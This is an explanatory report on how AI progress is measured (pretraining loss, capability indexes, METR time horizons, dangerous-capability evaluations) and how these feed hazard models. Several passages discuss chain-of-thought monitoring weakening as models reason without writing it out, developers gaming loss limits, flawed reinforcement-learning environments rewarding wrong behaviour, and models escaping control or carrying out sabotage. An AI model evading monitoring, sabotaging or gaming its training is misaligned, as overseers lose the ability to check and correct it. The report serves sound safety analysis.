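|---|---|---|
| really | 10% | 2.30 |
| like | 50% | 0.69 |
| chocolate | 20% | 1.61 |

The loss is the average of the last column, about 1.54. Raising e to that power gives the perplexity, about 4.6. On average, the model's predictions were as uncertain as a choice among 4.6 equally likely tokens. A perfect predictor would have a loss of 0 and a perplexity of 1.

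The loss also measures compression. Storing a token with probability p takes −log₂(p) bits, so a better predictor can fit the same text into a smaller file. On OpenAI's test, GPT-3.5 had a loss of 0.986, or about 1.42 bits per token. GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, had a loss of 0.761, or about 1.10 bits per token.

### Pachocki's case for a shared measure

Pachocki argues that AI developers mostly harness intelligence that comes from training a good predictor on a very large body of text. Training a model to predict text could teach it to add, for example, because a model that can add will better predict the digits after an equals sign. On this view, reinforcement learning and other later methods mainly draw out abilities that pretraining already created.

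He also thinks loss will outlast tests of particular skills. Today's tests would reveal little about GPT-2 or GPT-3, and by the time of GPT-4, models had come close to full marks on the tests from that earlier period. Loss has stayed informative, and new abilities have appeared as it fell. *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (Cornelißen, 2026) lists the levels that Pachocki picks out. Fluent conversation came at about 0.99. At about 0.91, models began to benefit from reasoning in writing before they answered. Large gains in cybersecurity and mathematics came below 0.8. When OpenAI switched to a model at about 0.76, solutions to long-open mathematical problems began to accumulate in a single Slack thread.

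Pachocki expects more abilities of this kind between 0.68 and 0.70. He doesn't know what they will be, and says developers may not be testing for them today. He thinks a similar run of breakthroughs could happen in AI research, perhaps as early as 2027.

He also worries about monitoring. OpenAI looks for bad intentions by reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. According to the Japanese news report *AI開発に共通の上限を、OpenAI主任科学者が提案 指標「パープレキシティ」の社内値を公開* (日本時事新聞, 2026), OpenAI's researchers found that models with lower loss can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning. They cautioned that loss is an imperfect guide to how easily people can monitor a model. But if the relationship holds, falling loss suggests both that AI is becoming more capable and that one of the main safeguards is weakening. This is a better reason to include loss in a hazard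 model than its link to capability alone, because other measures share that link.

The proposal has two parts. First, by the time anyone first uses a model in the 0.68–0.70 range, the leading developers should have agreed on how to evaluate such models, how to look for holes in the arguments for their safety, and what to disclose. Second, developers would adopt common limits tied to a monitoring milestone, for which Pachocki's example is a successor to monitoring the chain of thought. Once they reached the milestone, they would set the next limit. *OpenAI chief scientist proposes perplexity as a way to limit AI development* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) points out that Pachocki specifies neither the first limit nor who would check that companies obeyed it.

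Pachocki matched the abilities to the loss levels afterwards, so the link between them is weaker evidence than it looks. Mowshowitz quotes the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. The newer models had better training after pretraining as well as lower loss, so the series can't show how much each contributed to their abilities. For a hazard model, the past levels support a guess that danger will keep rising as loss falls, but they don't show how steeply.

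### The OpenAI figures

OpenAI did not train its models on the code it used to test them. The published chart has 13 points for released models and one for an unnamed internal model.

| Date | Model | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| March 2022 | GPT-3.5 | 0.986 |
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | 0.913 |
| November 2023 | GPT-4 Turbo | 0.909 |
| May 2024 | GPT-4o, o1 | 0.904 |
| February 2025 | GPT-4.5 | 0.876 |
| April 2025 | GPT-4.1, o3 | 0.902 |
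| August 2025 | GPT-5, GPT-5.1 | 0.893 |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 | 0.888 |
| February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex, GPT-5.4 | 0.871 |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 0.848 |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.828 |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 0.783 |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 |
| November 2026 | internal model | 0.732 |

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, writing for METR, left out the internal model when they fitted two lines, with slopes of 0.022 and 0.156 a year, that meet in February 2026. The ratio between the slopes depends on how one fits the trend, and METR now puts it at four to ten, according to a Swedish news report, Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

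When the next abilities should arrive depends heavily on the choice of slope, if Pachocki is right about the loss at which they appear. The internal model's loss is 0.032 above the top of his range and 0.052 above the bottom. At the new rate, OpenAI would reach the top within about two and a half months and the bottom in four. At the old rate, it would take nearly a year and a half to reach the top and almost two and a half years to reach the bottom.

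Nobody knows how low the loss can go, a weakness that Pachocki himself raises. If E, the floor in the scaling law, is 0.40 for OpenAI's code, the step from GPT-6.2 Astra to the internal model removed 8% of the avoidable error. If E is 0.65, the same step removed 26%. A small fall in loss near the floor could therefore reflect a large improvement, and a hazard model that treats every fall of 0.01 as equal progress would then understate the latest steps.

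An average over all tokens can also hide a large change in a rare skill. Imagine that one token in 10,000 depends on finding a subtle security flaw, and that a new model raises the probability of getting it right from 1% to 90%. The overall loss falls by only

ln(0.90 ÷ 0.01) ÷ 10,000 ≈ 0.00045

This fall in loss is less than a sixtieth of the gap between GPT-6.2 Astra and the internal model. A model could achieve the same fall by predicting code indentation slightly better.

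### Why the loss began to fall faster

One possible explanation for the break is that AI has begun to speed up pretraining research. If so, the faster rate may continue or increase, because better models would help to build the next ones. Pachocki credits AI with only a small part of the acceleration in 2026. In a footnote, he attributes most of it to long-term investment in research and compute, though he says AI contributed meaningfully to the design of the latest models. In a separate OpenAI report, summarised by 日本時事新聞, the pretraining team said that people had come up with every important idea behind GPT-6 Astra. For GPT-6.2 Astra, some researchers said they had developed ideas in conversation with OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, and some credited it with a key insight.

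In the LessWrong thread *gw's Shortform*, the pseudonymous commenter gw (2026) thinks that a backlog explains most of the break. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and its co-founder Greg Brockman described the model Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. OpenAI could then have used compute that had gone idle for a few progressively larger runs. Outsiders estimate that the largest runs take three or four months, which leaves time for such a sequence between Spud and GPT-6.2 Astra. The commenter calls this the default explanation that others have to beat, but does not claim to have proved it.

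The figures give this some support. GPT-4.5, an unusually large model, reached 0.876 in February 2025, and OpenAI released no model with a lower loss for another year. The flat stretch therefore partly reflects which models OpenAI chose to release. If the company was catching up, the average over the whole period is a better guide to its underlying pace than either of METR's slopes. From GPT-3.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra, the loss fell by 0.225 in four years and eight months, or about 0.048 a year. This is less than a third of the new rate, and progress could slow towards this average once OpenAI has used up the backlog.

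Anthropic's loss curve is a partial check, because Anthropic did not have the same two-year gap. METR sees signs that Anthropic's loss also fell faster in 2026, but they are less clear than OpenAI's. METR says this may be partly because OpenAI's loss was fairly flat before 2026, while Anthropic's kept falling. This suggests that the size of OpenAI's break is partly due to its own history, though it doesn't rule out a smaller acceleration across the industry.

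The break could also be partly an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the figures may not correct for a change of tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. With GPT-4o, OpenAI adopted a new tokenizer whose vocabulary is about twice as large. A larger vocabulary usually means fewer, longer tokens that are each harder to predict, so the loss per token rises even if the model is no worse. Without a correction, progress before 2026 would look slower than it was.

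If the new tokenizer needs 5% fewer tokens for the same code, GPT-5.2's loss per old token would be 0.844 instead of 0.888. The average fall from March 2022 to December 2025 would then be 0.038 a year instead of 0.026, and the fall over the next eleven months would be at a rate of 0.132 a year instead of 0.139. The second rate would be 3.5 times the first instead of 5.3 times, so a correction of this size would shrink the break but leave most of it.

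The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact, and OpenAI admits that its sample of unseen code is small. Mowshowitz doubts that the small sample explains the pattern. OpenAI tested every model on the same sample, so the effect of an unusually hard or easy passage would partly cancel out when the models are compared. A greater risk is that OpenAI's code is atypical, and that newer models have become better at predicting similar code without improving as much on other text.

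### Lower loss, lower score

Kaplan accepts that loss is an excellent research tool, which can forecast how strong a model will be at the end of pretraining. His main complaint is that it does not reflect what happens in reinforcement learning. He compares it with the AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss, but scored 130, 133 and 140. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news summary, also tabulates his examples from OpenAI:

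| Model | Loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The first three models have almost equal losses, so later training must explain most of the 22 points between them. GPT-4.5 is a more serious problem for this measure because it has the lowest loss of the four, yet scores 12 points below o3.

A change of scale cannot produce this reversal, because it would leave the models in the same order. If the hazard depends only on loss, GPT-4.5 is the more dangerous model, but if it depends only on the index, o3 is. Likewise, a rule against any model with a loss below 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, while a rule against any model scoring above 140 on the index would have done the opposite.

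Whether pretraining loss or the index is the better guide may depend on the danger. Raschka describes pretraining as giving a model knowledge and later training as letting the model access it. A danger that depended mainly on broad knowledge might therefore follow loss more closely, while one that required a model to carry out a long plan would probably follow the index. Loss can also fall as capability rises. According to 机器之心, Anthropic's unreleased model from November 2026 showed a large drop in loss and a clear jump in capability over Fable 5.2, the company's strongest released model.

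The acceleration also appears at different times in the two measures. The 90% acceleration that Epoch AI dates to April 2024 came in the middle of a period when OpenAI's loss hardly moved. When OpenAI's loss began to fall steeply in early 2026, neither Epoch's index nor METR's own capability index showed a matching change in trend. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread begun in 2024, nostalgebraist points out that the earlier acceleration came from OpenAI's models. Anthropic's scores did not accelerate until late 2025, when they too began to rise about twice as fast.

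Three METR researchers offered a possible explanation on 5 December. Models differ in how well they predict text and in how much they gain from producing more tokens, for example by reasoning for longer. Progress in using extra tokens raises benchmark scores without lowering the loss. If OpenAI's gains came mostly from longer reasoning in 2024 and 2025, and more from pretraining in 2026, the index could keep climbing steadily while the loss barely changed at first and then fell quickly. METR presents this as a hypothesis, in a note it reviewed less thoroughly than its research reports.

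Loss and the index give very different estimates of transition risk. With a speed exponent of ζ = 2, a sevenfold increase in speed multiplies the hazard rate by about 50, if the level of A has barely changed. A modeller using loss would put that jump in February 2026. A modeller using the index would find an increase of about 3.6 times in April 2024 and no unusual change in February 2026. If METR's hypothesis is right, each modeller is leaving out one source of ability, and a better hazard model would include both.

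### Comparing companies

OpenAI and Anthropic each measured loss on their own code, so their figures cannot be compared directly. Even on the same text, the figures would need adjusting for their different tokenizers. Davidmanheim explains that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their loss per token.

The effect is easy to see with invented numbers. Two models read the same 1,000 characters and predict them equally well, with a total loss of 200. The first model splits the text into 250 tokens and the second into 320, which gives

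200 ÷ 250 = 0.80 and 200 ÷ 320 = 0.625

A limit of 0.70 per token would stop the second model and allow the first, although they are equally good. Dividing by characters instead of tokens removes the difference, since both models have a loss of 0.20 per character. OpenAI employees replied to Davidmanheim that such adjustments are not hard and that their company had not made a specific proposal. He thought a company trying in good faith to reach a common rule should not leave others to explain why the rule needs adjusting.

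Kaplan says outsiders can for now compare only the slopes of the two companies' curves. But the slopes need the same correction. If total loss falls by 10% for both models in the example, the loss per token falls by 0.08 for the first and about 0.063 for the second.

Correcting for tokens still leaves the problem of which text to use. The companies would need a shared text that none of them had trained on, and somebody would have to keep it secret from them for years. The choice of text would also favour some companies, because one that trains heavily on code will look further ahead on a test of code than on one of novels.

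### Loss as a limit

Unlike a limit on compute, a limit on loss stops developers at the same point no matter how efficient their training methods become. Mowshowitz quotes a METR employee who, speaking personally, prefers loss to compute for roughly this reason but is not sure that loss is the right measure for pacing.

The second drawback Kaplan identifies is that developers could manipulate the measured loss. Changes to the training setup or test format can make the loss look worse without making the model weaker, so developers would give up almost nothing by evading a limit, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report. For example, a developer might save some of its code for a later stage of training. The loss on code at the end of pretraining would be higher, but the finished model could be just as good at programming.

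Zach Stein-Perlman raised the same objection in reply to Davidmanheim, who still considers loss harder to game than most measures. Both have a point, because the difficulty depends on whether a developer wants to lower or raise the loss. To get a lower loss on text it has never seen, a model must predict that text better, which is hard to fake. A benchmark score is easier to inflate, since a developer can train on similar questions. But a developer facing a limit wants its models to look worse, and Davidmanheim concedes that deliberately raising the loss on a given dataset would be trivial. OpenAI's past figures may therefore be more trustworthy than any it would report once a limit applied, unless outside inspectors could examine the training.

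The third drawback is that a limit on pretraining could make AI more dangerous. Companies that couldn't lower their loss further would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks carries a greater risk that models will act against people's intentions. Reinforcement learning trains models in artificial environments, which can reward the wrong behaviour if they are flawed. Anthropic has thousands of these environments and says there is evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. In a hazard model based on loss, such a limit would hold A constant, so the modelled hazard would stop rising while the actual hazard went up.

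How much this matters depends on what else the limit covers. Pachocki's wording includes "other measurements", which could restrict later training too. Kaplan wants developers to track three things alongside loss: the finished model's overall ability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Tracking overall ability would have caught o3. Tracking the ability to evade monitoring is closer to Pachocki's worry than tracking loss, because it tests the safeguard directly.

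Stein-Perlman thinks that limiting what models can do is the wrong approach whichever measure developers use, and would rather cap compute or delay the use of new models. Laboratories would keep improving their algorithms under a limit on loss, and he expects that if China stole those algorithms, the pause would probably end suddenly, with much of the progress it had held back ready for use. He also doubts that developers will soon be able to get strong evidence that resuming is safe. Pachocki's proposal needs such evidence because the limit is supposed to rise when monitoring reaches its milestone, and somebody has to judge when that has happened.

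## Capability indexes and task time horizons

Pretraining loss measures a model before the later training that has produced much of the recent progress. Capability indexes and time horizons capture the effects of that training because they score finished models on actual tasks. Both measures show AI progress speeding up in 2024, and Anthropic's index shows a further speed-up from late 2025. A hazard model that depends on the speed of progress would estimate a higher risk for each speed-up, so it matters whether the speed-ups come from the AI models or from the tests.

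### From test scores to ability

The Epoch Capabilities Index uses item response theory, a branch of statistics developed for exams in which different pupils answer different questions. The formula for a model's score on a benchmark is

score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is its steepness, meaning how sharply scores rise as ability passes D. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a fraction between 0 and 1. A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. Solving for ability gives

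C = D + ln(score ÷ (1 − score)) ÷ α

Suppose a benchmark has a difficulty of 150 and a steepness of 0.1. A model that scores 80% gets four questions right for each one it gets wrong. Dividing ln 4, which is about 1.39, by the steepness gives 13.9, and adding that to the difficulty gives an ability of about 164. If the steepness were 0.2, the same score would give an ability of about 157.

Epoch AI estimates D, α and C together by finding the values that best fit all the results. Lewis counts about 50 benchmarks and 200 models, and most models have results on fewer than half of the benchmarks. Results from models tested on both an old benchmark and a new one show how much harder the new one is.

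The conversion becomes unreliable when a benchmark is nearly saturated, meaning the best models answer almost everything correctly. With a steepness of 0.1, raising a score from 98% to 99% adds 7 points of ability, as much as raising it from 50% to 67%. Leading models have recently gained about 14 points a year, so one percentage point near the top of a test can look like half a year of progress. A few wrongly marked questions could have the same effect. The index therefore needs a steady supply of harder benchmarks.

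### From human working time to a horizon

To measure time horizons, METR collected 228 software tasks and timed professional engineers on them, usually with about four attempts per task. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, explain that a task's length is an average of the successful times. For 29% of the tasks METR had no usable measurement and relied on an expert's figure. It then ran each AI model on the tasks and fitted

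P(success) = σ(α(log h − log t))

where t is the length of the task and h is the model's time horizon. When t equals h, the chance of success is 50%. As an example, take logarithms to base 2 and let α be 0.7. A model with a horizon of four hours then has about an 80% chance of completing a one-hour task and a 20% chance of completing a 16-hour task.

This is Epoch AI's formula with log h in place of ability and log t in place of difficulty. Ability in METR's formula is therefore the logarithm of the horizon. If ability rises by the same amount every year, the horizon grows by the same factor every year. Using the rule that 5 index points roughly match one doubling,

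h = h₀ × 2^((C − C₀)/5)

where h₀ and C₀ are the horizon and index score at the start. A straight line on the index chart puts time into the exponent here, which produces the steep curve on the other chart. Two Claude models provide a rough check. Between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, the index rose by 5 points and the time horizon by about 1.3 doublings.

Lewis suspects that the exponential reflects people more than AI, because the time a person needs grows exponentially as a task gets harder for them. A "two-hour task" also takes two hours only for a particular group of people. METR's own staff completed some tasks from their codebase about ten times as fast as the outside engineers METR timed on them.

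Even on a logarithmic scale, equal increases in task time do not correspond to equal increases in difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian replaced METR's straight-line relationship between log time and difficulty with a flexible curve, which better predicted results left out of the fit. They found that 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for AI than two-minute tasks. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially.

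### How fast the scores have grown

According to Epoch AI, the best index score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards, which is the 90% acceleration mentioned earlier. These are some of the models that set records, with the 90% confidence intervals that Epoch AI gives for their scores:

| Release | Model | Index score | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
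| March 2023 | GPT-4 | 126.2 | 120.8–130.1 |
| May 2024 | GPT-4o | 128.8 | 124.2–130.7 |
| December 2024 | o1 | 142.7 | 140.9–143.7 |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 155.1 | 153.0–157.2 |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.7 | 159.0–164.9 |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | 159.3–165.8 |

The interval for Fable 5 is more than 6 points wide, which is about five and a half months of progress at the recent rate. The index can therefore show how much AI has improved over several years, but it can't reliably rank the latest models.

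METR estimated in March 2025 that time horizons doubled every seven months, or grew about 3.3-fold a year. After adding longer tasks, it estimated a doubling time of about four months for models released in 2024 and 2025, or eightfold growth a year. Horizons rose from four minutes for GPT-4 to about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, released almost three years later, which is one doubling every 4.6 months.

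The growth rate is more reliable than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) repeated the analysis while allowing for errors in the human times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The confidence intervals on individual horizons widened by 14%. But if the people METR timed were unusually fast or slow, every horizon could be wrong by a factor of 2.3. Opus 4.6's horizon, for example, could be anywhere from about 5 to 28 hours. In a model that puts a danger threshold at a certain horizon, an error of this size moves the predicted date of reaching it by about five months. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR gave its hardest tasks to its strongest engineers, because those tasks would look too short. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data needed to check this.

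### Where the tasks run out

METR's time-horizon chart ends with Claude Mythos in May 2026. Lewis estimates that completing another 6% of the tasks corresponds to about one doubling of the horizon. The suite has 228 tasks, so 6% is only about 14, and near the top of the range a few successes or failures can change the estimate substantially. A horizon longer than nearly all the tasks is extrapolated from the fitted curve.

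Longer tasks would solve this, but people have to complete them too. If METR wanted 50 tasks that each take a month, four attempts at each would take nearly 17 years of professional work. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues warned in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026) that the abilities most relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure. A hazard model based on time horizons therefore has its weakest data at the capability levels where most people expect the danger to be greatest.

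### Is the 2024 break real?

Epoch AI tested for acceleration by fitting eight curves to each of four measures, from a straight line to a hyperbola, which reaches infinity on a definite date. It then compared how well the curves predicted later results left out of the fit. For the index, the logarithm of the time horizon and a set of mathematics tests, the best fit was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models started with a jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. This result held for four ways of preparing the data, including one that stops frequent releases from looking like fast progress.

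Several other accelerating curves fit the data nearly as well. The data therefore support a speed-up, but they don't show whether the pace has settled at a new level or is still increasing. These two possibilities lead to very different projections in a hazard model that runs several years ahead.

Lewis proposes that the benchmarks caused the break. The many benchmarks released since 2024 mostly test mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, which are the strengths of reasoning models. Adding them to the index tilts it towards those skills, so the newest models gain points even if their general progress is steady. In the fitted formula, this tilt would raise both the ability of new models and the steepness of new benchmarks. Lewis finds that benchmarks released since 2024 are on average about 1.5 times as steep as older ones, or about twice as steep when he turns off a setting in the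 fit that pulls the values together.

He suggests that METR's tasks have a similar join. The easiest quarter are mostly short, single actions, and the rest are longer projects. Scores began rising faster at about the point where models moved from the first group to the second. If a project takes ten steps, raising the success rate per step from 90% to 95% raises the rate for the whole project from 35% to 60%. Steady progress would then look slow on the short tasks and fast on the long ones. Passing more tasks can also lower a model's estimated horizon. If someone changes the data so that Opus 4.6 passes all the short tasks it failed, its horizon falls by about 25%, because the fitted curve becomes steeper and crosses 50% earlier.

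The fourth measure, a coding benchmark called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. This fits Lewis's explanation, since WeirdML is a single test with a fairly low steepness. Epoch AI's explanation is that WeirdML allows only five attempts and no outside tools, and developers have not aimed their reinforcement learning at such conditions. Only about a year of WeirdML data predates reasoning models, which also makes a break hard to detect. Both explanations predict a break on tests that suit reasoning models and none elsewhere, so the WeirdML result can't be used to choose between them.

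Longer tasks are barely harder within Nguyen and Fithian's flat stretch, which counts somewhat against Lewis. Much of the growth in horizons from four minutes in 2023 to about an hour in early 2025 fell within that stretch, so the chart probably exaggerates progress before the break. Correcting it would make the later progress look faster by comparison.

AI progress clearly sped up in 2024, because o1 scored 14 points above GPT-4o, which came out only seven months earlier. Lewis calls his evidence far from conclusive, but the doubt is about how large the speed-up was and how many skills it covered. Epoch AI warns that its three accelerating measures mostly test programming and mathematics, where computers can check the answers. A modeller could reasonably apply the speed-up to the risk of AI-assisted hacking, but would need other evidence to apply it to the risk of political manipulation.

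### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The later break appears mainly in Anthropic's internal figures, which METR examined between 12 August and 29 October 2026. METR used the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff and interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees. Anthropic provided data on pretraining, reinforcement learning, computing power, staffing and benchmark results, including results for unreleased models. METR did not have unrestricted access to those models or to the company's systems. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) notes that Amodei called for the industry to slow down during the assessment. METR is funded by donations and took no payment from Anthropic, although it did use free tokens.

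Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the report, but METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had done so. Because Anthropic redacted so much, the published case rests largely on the AECI. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains that the AECI covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Few results link the internal benchmarks to the public ones, so AECI scores are not directly comparable with scores on Epoch AI's index.

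Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's main estimate that Anthropic's scores on a capability index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR's other analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. The figure fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers, possibly because the index understated the capabilities of Anthropic's earlier models or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. METR concludes that the pace has roughly doubled for well-specified tasks, but says it would not be surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3.

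METR guesses that AI is responsible for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%. If progress is now 1.9 times as fast as before, AI would account for about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, and progress without AI would be about 1.2 times as fast. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR confidently rules out faster growth in training compute as the cause. METR's reasons for crediting AI are redacted, so outsiders largely cannot check the 80% estimate.

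Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates what doubling the overall pace of AI progress would require. Algorithms are only one source of progress, so they would have to improve about two to three times as fast. Researchers' labour is only one input to better algorithms, and if it matters as much as computing power, its productivity must rise by the square of that speed-up, or four to nine times. New ideas also get harder to find, so she puts the gain needed today at about ten times. Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about 12 times, although people can easily misjudge their own productivity. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment.

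The index also affects Anthropic's safety policy. The policy sets one threshold at twice the fastest sustained rate of progress from before AI contributed much, provided AI is a plausible cause of the increase. Cotra thinks Anthropic has already crossed it, while the company has told investors only that it "may imminently" do so. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the policy's early-warning threshold. An estimate of 1.9 puts Anthropic close to a doubling, whereas 1.4 would leave it well short.

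### A jump, a steeper slope, or a late arrival

Part of the acceleration may have been a single jump. In April 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above the trend of its earlier models. That trend had risen by 13.6 points a year, so the jump was worth about five months of progress. Opus 4.7, released soon afterwards, was only 1 point above the old trend. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) says that someone who looks only at public models can still argue that the jump at Mythos was the only change, but that the unreleased models in METR's chart rule this out.

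A jump combined with a smaller acceleration remains possible. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) redrew METR's chart and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one fits the data quite well. In METR's own fit, scores rise by about 29 points a year after the break. Whether progress came from a jump or a steeper slope affects forecasts, because a jump benefits a company once, while a steeper slope adds to its lead every year.

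Epoch AI's public scores are little help in judging whether progress has lastingly accelerated. The index rose at 14.3 points a year from Opus 4.6 in February 2026 to Opus 5 in July, hardly faster than before, but the confidence intervals run from about 5 to 25 points a year. The case for a lasting acceleration therefore depends on models that outsiders cannot test.

Another explanation, from nostalgebraist, is that reinforcement learning sped up each company's progress once, and that Anthropic's speedup came later than OpenAI's. If AI had caused a second acceleration on top of the one in 2024, the best score should now be rising four times as fast as it originally did, but it is rising only about twice as fast. Anthropic has simply replaced OpenAI as the company setting the records.

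Epoch AI's scores make it possible to check the dates. Each rate in this table comes from the first and last models of the period, so the rates are rough:

| Company | Period | Index points per year |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4 to GPT-4o (March 2023 to May 2024) | 2 |
| OpenAI | o1 to GPT-5.5 Pro (December 2024 to April 2026) | 14 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3 Opus to Sonnet 4.5 (February 2024 to September 2025) | 13 |
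| Anthropic | Sonnet 4.5 to Fable 5 (September 2025 to June 2026) | 22 |

The two companies did speed up at different times, as nostalgebraist claims. Their speedups look less similar in size, but GPT-4's score is so uncertain that OpenAI's early rate could easily have been 7 points a year.

A bigger difficulty for nostalgebraist's explanation is that Anthropic already had a reasoning model in February 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 7.5 points above the company's best model of four months earlier, a jump similar to o1's over GPT-4o. Anthropic's scores then rose by only about 9 points a year until September. If this explanation is right, the boost in late 2025 must have come from using far more reinforcement learning, since the technique was not new to Anthropic.

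METR had data on Anthropic's reinforcement learning and still credits AI with most of the current acceleration. But it thinks other factors influenced the start of the acceleration in late 2025. Both accounts could therefore be partly right, with reinforcement learning starting the acceleration and AI assistance sustaining it. In 2027, a single boost from reinforcement learning should leave Anthropic's scores rising in a straight line at the new rate, while growing help from AI should make the line even steeper.

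### The frontier score as a hazard input

The estimates of Anthropic's acceleration differ enough to matter in a hazard model with transition risk. The last column shows how much the hazard rate rises when the speed exponent ζ is 2 and capability is held fixed.

| Estimate | Speed compared with before October 2025 | Increase in hazard rate |
|---|---|---|
| METR, lowest alternative | 1.1× | 1.2× |
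| METR, all developers' models | 1.4× | 2.0× |
| dprkay, slope after a jump | 1.63× | 2.7× |
| METR, main estimate | 1.9× | 3.6× |
| METR, highest alternative | 2.9× | 8.4× |

The lowest and highest hazards differ by a factor of seven, although METR calculated both from much the same data. A modeller should therefore use the whole range instead of only the main estimate.

The frontier score, the best index score of any model so far, still has strengths that compute and loss lack. It rises whether a model improves through more compute, better algorithms or later training, and Epoch AI publishes it for anyone to use. It also covers many more skills than METR's software tasks.

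Because a capability index combines many skills into one score, models with the same score can still differ in dangerous skills such as hacking. Developers and test-makers also concentrate on skills that are easy to mark, so the index measures mathematics better than deception or persuasion. A modeller who uses it to estimate those dangers has to assume that they rise along with the tested skills.

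Public scores also miss models that a company uses only internally. Mythos Preview is not among Epoch AI's record-setting models, and Anthropic's first entry in 2026 is Fable 5 in June, about two months after Mythos Preview. Mowshowitz quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford, who points out that AI companies can run their own models with perhaps 10,000 times as much computing power as the public uses. If the main danger is that a model escapes control inside a laboratory, public scores reflect that danger late and probably understate it.

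Like effective compute, the frontier score leaves out how many developers have reached a given level. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 157.3 in July 2026, a little over four months after the best models passed that score. The frontier score did not change, but one more company could now build, release or lose control of a model that capable.

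## Evaluations of dangerous capabilities

A capability index can rise because AI models have become better at mathematics, at hacking or at both. Dangerous-capability evaluations avoid this ambiguity because each tests for a single severe harm. Most cover cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, or the automation of AI research. They come closer to the harm itself than any other test of models, but their results are hard to convert into an annual probability of catastrophe.

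### Three kinds of test

Automated evaluations are the cheapest. A model answers questions or attempts tasks, and a computer marks the results. In a capture-the-flag challenge, the model has to break into a small system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. A cyber range is a larger test in which the model must carry out a whole attack on a simulated network. Developers can run the same test on every model, so automated tests supply most of the data on trends. But a model that passes a biology exam may still not be much use to someone in a laboratory.

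In expert-graded tests, specialists try to get dangerous help from a model and judge how useful that help is. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments*, these tests take longer than automated ones but can explore more complex scenarios and give better evidence about real-world risk. The results depend on the experts' judgment, so two panels may grade the same model differently.

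An uplift trial, which compares people with and without access to an AI model, comes closest to what a hazard model needs, but it takes many volunteers. Suppose an AI model raises novices' success rate on a simulated task from 10% to 20%. With 50 people in each group, a typical 95% confidence interval for the improvement would run from about −4 to 24 percentage points, so the trial could not rule out that the AI model gave no help.

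Developers often start by checking whether a new model is more capable than one they have already assessed. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic concluded that the model did not advance the frontier beyond the company's most capable model. This check saves a lot of testing, but any mistake in assessing the older model carries over to the new one.

### From results to thresholds

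Companies tie these results to capability thresholds. A threshold describes a dangerous ability, and the company's safety framework sets out the safeguards it needs once a model has that ability. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) has four thresholds:

- significantly helping people with a basic technical education to make and use known kinds of chemical or biological weapons
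- replacing the rare experts whom a well-funded team would need to develop new ones
- being able to carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely
- automating or dramatically speeding up research in key fields, including AI

For the first threshold, Anthropic's safeguards include filters that block dangerous requests, access controls and protection against theft of the model.

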